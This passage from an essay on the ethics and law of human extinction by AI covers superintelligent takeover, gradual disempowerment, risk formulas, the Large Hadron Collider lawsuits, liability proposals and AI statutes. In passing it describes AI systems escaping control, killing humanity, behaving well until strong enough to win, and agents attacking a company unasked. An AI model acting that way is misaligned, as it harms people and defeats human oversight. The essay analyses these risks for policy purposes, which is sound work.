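He is probably right, but the example shows only that there are some sacrifices people won't make to preserve the species. The two futures treat everyone now alive very differently. To find out whether humanity matters at all, we should give everyone now alive the same hundred good years and the same painless death in both futures, and ask people whether they would rather humans or aliens came next. Many would probably choose humans. Frick and his critics disagree about whether that choice reflects something valuable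 about humanity or just loyalty to our own kind.

### How three views judge extinction by superintelligence

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. If a superintelligence killed more and more people over a week, almost everyone would agree that each death made the catastrophe worse. The equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinction views would differ only once the last person died.

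The method therefore matters most on the equivalence view, which counts nothing after that point.

| How the superintelligence ends humanity | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It persuades everyone, with honest arguments, to stop having children | Not bad | Still a great loss | Good |
| It kills everyone violently | Terrible because of the suffering and deaths | Terrible, with a further loss afterwards | Terrible for those killed, better afterwards |
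| It kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning | Bad if a painless death harms the person who dies | A great loss even if the deaths harm nobody | Most object to the killing but prefer the result |

Torres adds that a slow extinction could cause suffering that other disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. This suffering, like the despair that Scheffler predicts, can count as a harm on an equivalence view.

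Torres also warns that some philosophers define "humanity" to include AI descendants with a moral status at least equal to ours. By that definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Someone who would be happy for machines to replace us could therefore sign the same petition against human extinction as someone who would be appalled by the idea. For most of the analysis, Torres sets this case aside and assumes that the superintelligence has no moral value.

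All three groups can agree that extinction by AI would be bad, at least because of the suffering and early deaths it caused. A few radical environmentalists want to kill everyone, but most people with a pro-extinction view, including Benatar, reject killing. Torres mostly favours the equivalence view and doubts the predictions of doom, yet still thinks people should try to prevent such a catastrophe. So we can oppose a violent takeover without settling the dispute about *L*, but we have to settle it, or at least take a side, to decide how much medical progress to give up for a slightly lower risk of takeover.

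### Losing control with nobody dead

The disagreement among all of these views begins with the last death, but people could lose most of what they hoped for from the future without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers, whose wages make up about 60% of the American economy and give them money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

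Now suppose AI systems gradually become better and cheaper at nearly all of this work. A company that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge falls behind its rivals. After thirty years, AI companies pay almost all the taxes and machines do most of the policing. Citizens still vote, but a general strike would stop nothing, and a government that ignored them would lose very little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

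An attempt to repair one part of society can put more strain on another. The obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, could keep everyone fed, but people would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment:

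- In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of influence keeps shrinking.
- In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or the economy stops maintaining what people depend on. This could end in extinction.

The authors call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". People would have lost their means of regaining it, including striking, refusing to pay taxes, and threatening revolt.

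In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people would see what was happening, interpret it, organise and fight back. Beliefs about the future can change it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could likewise start political movements long before AI was powerful enough to justify the fear. He expects any path towards disempowerment to branch, and perhaps to reverse.

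History mostly supports Jedlička, but in every historical case rulers still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance becomes harder as AI takes over the work. If both are right, a strike would be most effective in the early years, when most people would be getting richer and have little reason to strike. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but doesn't show that people could recover from it once it was complete.

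It is also hard to say how bad a comfortable loss of control would be. For the people alive at the time, it would plainly be better than death. An equivalence view gives little reason to consider it a catastrophe if they live long and contented lives. Someone who hoped that humanity would settle the galaxy or finish moral philosophy might think it nearly as bad as extinction. Someone who counts only welfare could even prefer that conscious successors replace us, if they would fill the future with happy lives and the AI systems that ruled us would leave it mostly empty.

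### Catastrophe and permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep these possibilities apart. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let *E* be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The total chance of a permanent outcome is

*p*(existential) = *p*(cat) × (1 − *Q*(cat)) + *P*(*E* ∩ *C*ᶜ)

Here *p*(cat) is the chance of the catastrophe, and *Q*(cat) is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens. The last term is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

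Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one is 80%, and the chance of losing control quietly is 3%. The total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03, or 5%. The table shows how three policies might change it.

| Policy | *p*(cat) | *Q*(cat) | Permanent loss through catastrophe | Permanent loss without one | Total |
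|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Food stores and plans for rebuilding | 10% | 90% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Rules that mostly prevent smaller catastrophes | 4% | 60% | 1.6% | 3% | 4.6% |
| Laws that keep important decisions with people | 10% | 80% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The rules against smaller catastrophes lower the chance of a catastrophe, the chance of permanent loss through one, and the total chance of permanent loss. They leave the 3% chance of losing control quietly unchanged. *Q*(cat) still falls from 80% to 60%, which can make recovery seem less likely under the rules. It falls because the rules prevent many disasters that people would have recovered from, so a larger share of the remaining ones are permanent. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a policy by *Q*(cat) alone.

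Permanence also needs separate evidence. A society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later, so calling the loss irreversible requires explaining why no realistic route to recovery remains. Extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and some depend very little on global infrastructure. An AI that brought down every government would still need some way to reach the survivors.

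The 5% in the example is the risk of permanent loss of any kind, including extinction. If extinction accounts for one percentage point, a government that worried only about extinction would ignore four-fifths of that risk. Someone with an equivalence view might accept that, and might worry more about the 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills a great many people but leaves the survivors able to recover. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future would probably start with the 3% chance of losing control quietly, even though that could happen without anyone dying.

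## How can law deal with a harm that nobody would survive?

Governments usually discourage dangerous behaviour by making people pay for the harm they cause. When a factory poisons its neighbours, they can sue for damages, and the prospect of paying gives the owners a reason to be careful. This requires a living claimant and a defendant with enough money, and human extinction would leave neither. A disaster that killed half of humanity would leave plenty of claimants, but at only $1 million per death their claims would come to $4 quadrillion, and no company has a hundredth of that.

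Even in theory, the legal damages for extinction could be small. The American law professor Eric Johnson points out in *The Black Hole Case* that courts in the United States award nothing for death itself. Relatives can often claim for their own loss, and the dead person's estate can claim for pain suffered beforehand. But someone who instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones will generally owe nothing. If everybody died in the same instant, there would be no pain and no bereaved relatives, so the damages would be zero and a court would ignore both *D* and *L* in the earlier notation.

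The law therefore has to act before the harm occurs. Legislators can regulate the activity or make it a crime to create the danger, as people who want to outlaw omnicide and postericide propose. Judges can order someone to stop, and a few people have already asked courts for such orders to prevent the world's destruction.

### Suing to stop the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in September 2008, some people feared that it might produce a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth. Physicists use the collider to smash protons together at almost the speed of light. It lies in a tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland and belongs to CERN, a research organisation that European governments run jointly.

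Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii that March. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they described two other ways the world might end. One was a runaway reaction that would turn the Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter, and the other involved magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. The defendants were CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory.

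Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The government replied that the collider was not its project. It had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and helped build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets. It could attend CERN council meetings but not vote. According to Ashley Tan, an editor at a Michigan technology law review, the government also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him.

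Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September. According to *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008), she found no major federal action, so the dispute did not arise under federal law and she had no power to hear it. She did not need to decide whether the plaintiffs' fear was too hypothetical to give them standing, the right to bring a case.

Wagner appealed and lost on that point. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury. They also said that the lack of an environmental study would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that a ruling against the American government would not stop CERN, which nobody had properly served with the lawsuit.

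The government's argument about personal injury seems perverse, because it would make a danger harder to challenge the more people it threatened. The appeal judges did not adopt it, and in 2007 the Supreme Court had allowed Massachusetts to sue over climate change even though the whole world shared the risk. The plaintiffs' more ordinary problem was that they had sued the wrong party under the wrong statute. CERN is immune from lawsuits in France and Switzerland, but Johnson thinks an American court could have heard a case against it, because it had arranged for Fermilab, in Illinois, to handle about an eighth of the collider's data. The plaintiffs would still have needed to show that switching on the collider broke some law.

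An applicant asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order in a case against Austria, and the court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Germany helps run CERN, so a German woman living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from the site, asked the German courts to make the government press for collisions no more powerful than those in older machines. Two lower courts turned her down because they thought the danger too unlikely.

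In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also rejected her complaint, but it first set out when a government must guard against the end of the world. The judges held that the greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must protect people from it. If a scientific project could cause apocalyptic damage, experts must be able to rule that damage out for practical purposes. When such a disaster is a comprehensible possibility that scientists are discussing or cannot completely exclude, the government has to take precautions and stop any participation in the project.

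The judges ruled the woman's complaint inadmissible, although it sounds as though she could have won under this rule. They distinguished real doubts from purely hypothetical chains of events. They regarded the latter as a remaining risk that everyone in a technological society has to bear, because they thought large-scale basic research would hardly be possible otherwise. Besides saying that nobody had disproved the danger, the woman had to explain coherently how the disaster would happen, and SBS reported that in the court's view she had not done so. The judges also left it to the government to weigh the scientists' disagreements, so they did not assess the physics themselves.

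Irreversibility did help her on a point of procedure. The judges did not make her finish her ordinary lawsuit first, partly because the collider would reach the energy she feared before that lawsuit ended and, if she was right, she would then have lost her rights for good.

Sancho called his defeat a success, telling reporters that the lawsuit had pressured CERN into a safety study, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. CERN's spokesman called this "absolute nonsense" and pointed to formal reviews in 2003 and 2007, before the Hawaii lawsuit.

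### A tiny chance of an unlimited loss

If a judge had been able to hear the case in full, the judge would first have had to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order to stop until a trial can settle the dispute. A plaintiff normally has to show irreparable harm, which a later payment or order could not put right. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) connects this idea with option value, the value of keeping choices open. An injunction against the collider would have preserved that value, because CERN could still have switched the machine on later if it proved to be safe, whereas nobody could have reversed the destruction of the Earth.

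Judges have occasionally stopped an activity just because it was dangerous. In the 1940s, a coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway company feared that the mountainside would slide onto its tracks. The trial judge refused to stop the mining because a landslide was unlikely to happen while a train was passing. The appeal judges reversed him in 1946 and wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

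Nobody could apply those words literally, because every train journey carries some risk of death. In practice, judges weigh the strength of the plaintiff's case against the harm on each side. Johnson applies a test that American courts often used at the time, which required a plaintiff to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in their favour.

An injunction would idle thousands of workers and delay great discoveries, but a black hole would destroy everything, which is clearly the greater hardship. So the case depends entirely on whether the plaintiffs have raised serious questions. A judge, who might have only ten days before the hearing, can't find that out by checking the physics. One of CERN's own theorists suggested that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow the main safety paper.

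Expert witnesses don't solve the problem. American judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory and whether most scientists accept it. Only the destruction of the Earth could confirm the theory that the collider will destroy it. Most particle physicists thought the machine was safe, but many of them depended on CERN for their work, and the plaintiffs' complaint was that these physicists had misjudged their own experiment.

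In November 2008, the Supreme Court insisted on a stricter test in a case about naval sonar and whales. A plaintiff has to show that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction, not just possible. This stops the size of the loss from deciding everything, but it goes wrong in the other direction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is not "likely", so on a strict reading a judge would have to refuse the injunction, although the risk amounts to 8 million deaths on average. (When Congress has already decided what comes first, as the Supreme Court believed in *TVA v. Hill*, a judge has much less balancing to do.)

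An obvious alternative is to multiply the loss by its probability. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula of this kind for accidents in 1947. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident times the whole loss:

*B* < probability × loss

If the end of the world is an infinite loss, the expected-loss formula is useless. The main safety paper had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The expected loss is zero if that means a probability of zero, and infinite if it means any probability above zero, even one in a trillion.

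Assigning a finite value to the loss doesn't help much. Judge Richard Posner did this for an older collider on Long Island, which critics feared might produce strangelets. He estimated that its benefits would exceed its ordinary costs by $400 million over ten years, and he assumed a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over the same period. The table shows the expected cost of that chance under different values for the loss, all of which Johnson discusses.

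| How the loss is valued | Total loss | Expected loss at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for instant, universal death | $0 | $0 |
| $50,000 per life, doubled for future people, then discounted (Posner) | $500 trillion | $500 million |
| $5 million per life, present people only | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| $129,000 per year of life, with 6 billion people alive for 5 billion years | $3.9 septillion | $3.9 quintillion |
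| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

On Posner's figures, the collider had a net loss of $100 million. Johnson replaced Posner's $50,000 with $35,000, raised the benefits of the research by a similar proportion, and calculated a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people, but including it would still leave a gain of about $950 million. Neither could defend his numbers precisely enough to show that the other was wrong.

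Posner valued each life at $50,000, instead of a more usual $5 million, because people demand very little money to accept very small risks. Johnson objects that someone who dies in an unlikely accident is just as dead as someone who dies in a likely one. That is a good reason to prefer $5 million, but a judge would still have to decide whether to count people who haven't been born. Counting them multiplies the loss by more than 100 million, and no statute specifies whether judges should.

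### Judging the people who assess the risk

The probability is as hard to settle as the loss. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety paper, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson replies, following three Oxford philosophers, that a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is sound. Let *p* be the calculated probability, *q* the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and *d* the chance of disaster if it does. The real probability is then

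(1 − *q*)*p* + *qd*

Johnson cites an estimate that as many as one in 100 life-science papers contain errors serious enough to justify withdrawal. Suppose *q* is also one in 100 and *d* is one in a million. The total is then about one in 100 million, which is 10³² times the calculated figure. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 deaths on average, and almost all of that average comes from the possibility of a mistake.

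The weak point is *d*, because nobody knows its value and the one used here is invented. Any safety argument might contain a mistake, even the argument that a new kind of telescope won't end the world, so a judge who always reasoned this way would stop every project. The reasoning is more persuasive when somebody has described how the disaster would happen and other experts have taken the description seriously, as Shue requires.

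Johnson proposes that judges leave the physics alone and examine the people who assessed the risk, which is the kind of work courts already do. He suggests four lines of inquiry:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly
- how likely the assessors are to have made mistakes in their data, assumptions or calculations
- whether their group's culture could have led them to overlook a danger
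- whether they stand to gain from calling the activity safe

This history reflects badly on CERN. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on a theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once, until a respected physicist questioned it in 2004. The 2008 safety paper argued instead from the slow growth of some black holes and the survival of certain stars. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". CERN's chief scientist said that officials had been told to describe the probability as zero, not as very small. CERN could also make mistakes. In 2007, a magnet exploded during a test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had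 missed.

Johnson would also compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's work. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall was confident that the collider was safe, but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough damage.

Johnson does not conclude that the collider was dangerous, and he leaves open whether a judge should have stopped it. People with a stake in the answer can still be right, and CERN's changing arguments may show that its physicists took criticism seriously. The evidence from white dwarfs, which are small, dense stars, is also fairly independent of CERN's culture. Cosmic rays have been striking these stars for a very long time. If such collisions could make dangerous black holes, some of the white dwarfs that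 astronomers can see should no longer exist. This argument doesn't depend on our survival either, so it avoids the objection to relying on humanity's good record so far. A judge who studied only the assessors would miss this argument. Johnson's method therefore seems better for deciding how closely to examine a safety argument than for deciding whether to stop the experiment.

His questions apply easily to AI companies, which do much of their own safety testing and would lose a lot of money if they judged their systems too dangerous to sell. But nobody has told their researchers to call the probability zero. When a senior scientist such as Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, a judge can hardly say that no serious expert has raised the question. This kind of danger would also be hard to call purely hypothetical under the German test, though a German court would probably still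 let the government weigh the experts' disagreement.

### Making developers pay for risks they cannot insure

In 2024 the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a less blunt remedy than stopping a technology. He argued that courts should make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe while there are still people to compensate. Developers would be strictly liable, so injured people would not have to prove carelessness. If an AI system caused an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

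Suppose, for example, that a company can pay at most $100 billion, including its insurance. Its new system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that leads to $100 million in damages, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same kind of failure killing a million people. At $10 million per life, those deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. Multiplied by the one-in-a-thousand chance, that is an expected loss of $10 billion.

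Under ordinary liability, the company expects to pay $10 million on average for the smaller accident and only $100 million for the catastrophe, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full $10 trillion. Together, these payments cover about 1% of the expected harm, leaving $9.9 billion uncovered. Since the smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, a court could recover that amount on average by adding $99 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

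Suppose a safety measure would cost $3 billion and halve both risks. Under ordinary liability it would save the company $55 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. With Weil's punitive damages it would save about $5 billion, which would give the company a reason to prevent a catastrophe it could never pay for.

Weil's proposal faces serious constitutional obstacles in the United States. Courts have traditionally reserved punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil proposes dropping this requirement. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and that juries may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. In the example, they are 990 times the ordinary damages, and they are for harm that people could have suffered but didn't. A statute authorising such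 awards would give companies fair warning, but it might not satisfy the Court.

The proposal also works only if the right kind of accident happens first. The attack by some 700 OpenAI agents on another company this summer is a good candidate, because AI systems did something harmful that nobody had asked them to do. A lawsuit over bad medical advice from a chatbot would reveal much less about the danger of a takeover. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would cause no earlier accident, so its developer would never pay damages.

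At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people in an extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The company in the example can't pay more than $100 billion, so even if a smaller accident were certain to happen first, punitive damages could cover an extinction risk of at most about one in 800,000. Many AI researchers think the risk is thousands of times higher. Including *L* would lower the limit further, and a jury would have to put a price on *L*.

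Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems became more dangerous. Insurers might then demand better safety measures, or prevent a launch by refusing cover. American law has done the opposite for nuclear power, capping what the industry must pay for an accident since 1957, because companies would not build power stations if they faced unlimited claims. Weil's proposal could work well for disasters somewhat larger than a company can afford. It would help against extinction mostly by giving companies a reason to avoid the smaller accidents that might come first.

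### Protesters and the defence of necessity

People can also put the danger before a jury by breaking the law and explaining why in court. Members of the group Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and prosecutors charged several of them. The defendants planned to argue necessity, the defence that allows someone to break into a cabin to escape a blizzard. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena to testify. The group said the trial would be the first in which jurors considered the threat of extinction by AI.

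Jurors considering a necessity defence have much less to decide than a judge considering an injunction. In California, they have to decide whether the defendants reasonably believed that they were acting in an emergency to prevent significant harm, and whether the defendants had an adequate legal alternative. The jurors don't have to estimate the probability of extinction or decide whether future people count.

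Those requirements still make the defence difficult. Blocking a door for an afternoon does little to prevent extinction, and protesters have legal alternatives, such as campaigning or writing to their representatives. For reasons like these, a federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that people who protest indirectly against a government policy can't use the necessity defence, although state courts don't have to follow that ruling. The emergency requirement is especially awkward for an irreversible harm. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity gets only one chance, it may be too late for anyone to act by the time the danger is immediate.

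Even an acquittal would decide only that these defendants had not committed a crime. It would not require OpenAI to change anything or commit any court to a view about how bad extinction is.

### Fifty deaths or eight billion?

Johnson says that the collider case would have been easy if a world safety agency had set standards for accelerators and CERN had broken one. A judge can enforce a rule without understanding the physics behind it. Legislators have begun to write rules for advanced AI, but most have defined the dangers without making extinction a separate category.

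California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting obligations under the AI Act. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers all global catastrophes, including any that new technologies might cause.

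| Text | Does it name human extinction? | Does it count deaths or money? | Does it mention irreversibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in 2025 | No | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| EU code of practice | No | No fixed number | Yes, as one feature that can make a risk systemic |
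| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (US) | Yes, in its definition of existential risk | No | Only by naming extinction |

New York has since amended its act to follow California's more closely. The act of Congress is the only one of the four that mentions extinction. It requires federal officials to assess the risks and plan for them, but it places no duties on AI companies. The laws that bind companies cover extinction only as an event that kills more than 50 people.

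There are good reasons to set a low threshold. If an incident kills 50 people, prosecutors can count the deaths and courts can hear from survivors. Engineers and officials can also learn from near misses if companies must report them, whereas nobody would be left to report an extinction. Many precautions are the same at every scale. A developer that keeps a system from helping a terrorist kill 100 people with a virus has probably made it harder to kill millions, and lawmakers can require that precaution without settling disputes about population ethics.

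However, a low threshold does not rank the risks above it. Suppose one failure has a 1% chance of killing 60 people, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Both are catastrophic risks under California's threshold. A regulator who tried to minimise the number of catastrophes would work on the first, because it is 100 times as likely. Yet the first causes 0.6 deaths on average, and the second causes 800,000. The fines do not correct this, because California can charge at most $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow a published safety plan, however many lives depended on the plan.

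Some permanent losses might never cross the threshold. If people lost control of their governments and economies gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there might be no single incident and no deaths to count. SB 53 lists an AI system's escape from its developer's control, but only as one way of causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Under the EU code, loss of control is a danger in its own right, and companies should also consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. That criterion would apply to gradual disempowerment as well as to extinction.

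A separate threshold would be hard to enforce because no official could observe that a company had crossed it. A prosecutor would have to prove a forecast, as with postericide, and the company could spend years arguing that its own forecast was as good as the government's. The law could more easily avoid both problems by basing duties on things officials can observe. It could require outside experts to examine a system before release if its developer could not show that people would still be able to shut it down. An official can check whether the examination took place, and a judge can order the company to wait for it without first deciding how likely extinction is.

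A rule like that would make sense on an equivalence view, since 8 billion deaths are far worse than 50 even if nothing else is lost. Someone with a further-loss view would want the same examination but would accept a longer delay and a higher cost to make it thorough. A law that treated killing everyone as worse than killing 99% of people would be much harder to write, because a developer would take nearly the same precautions against both.
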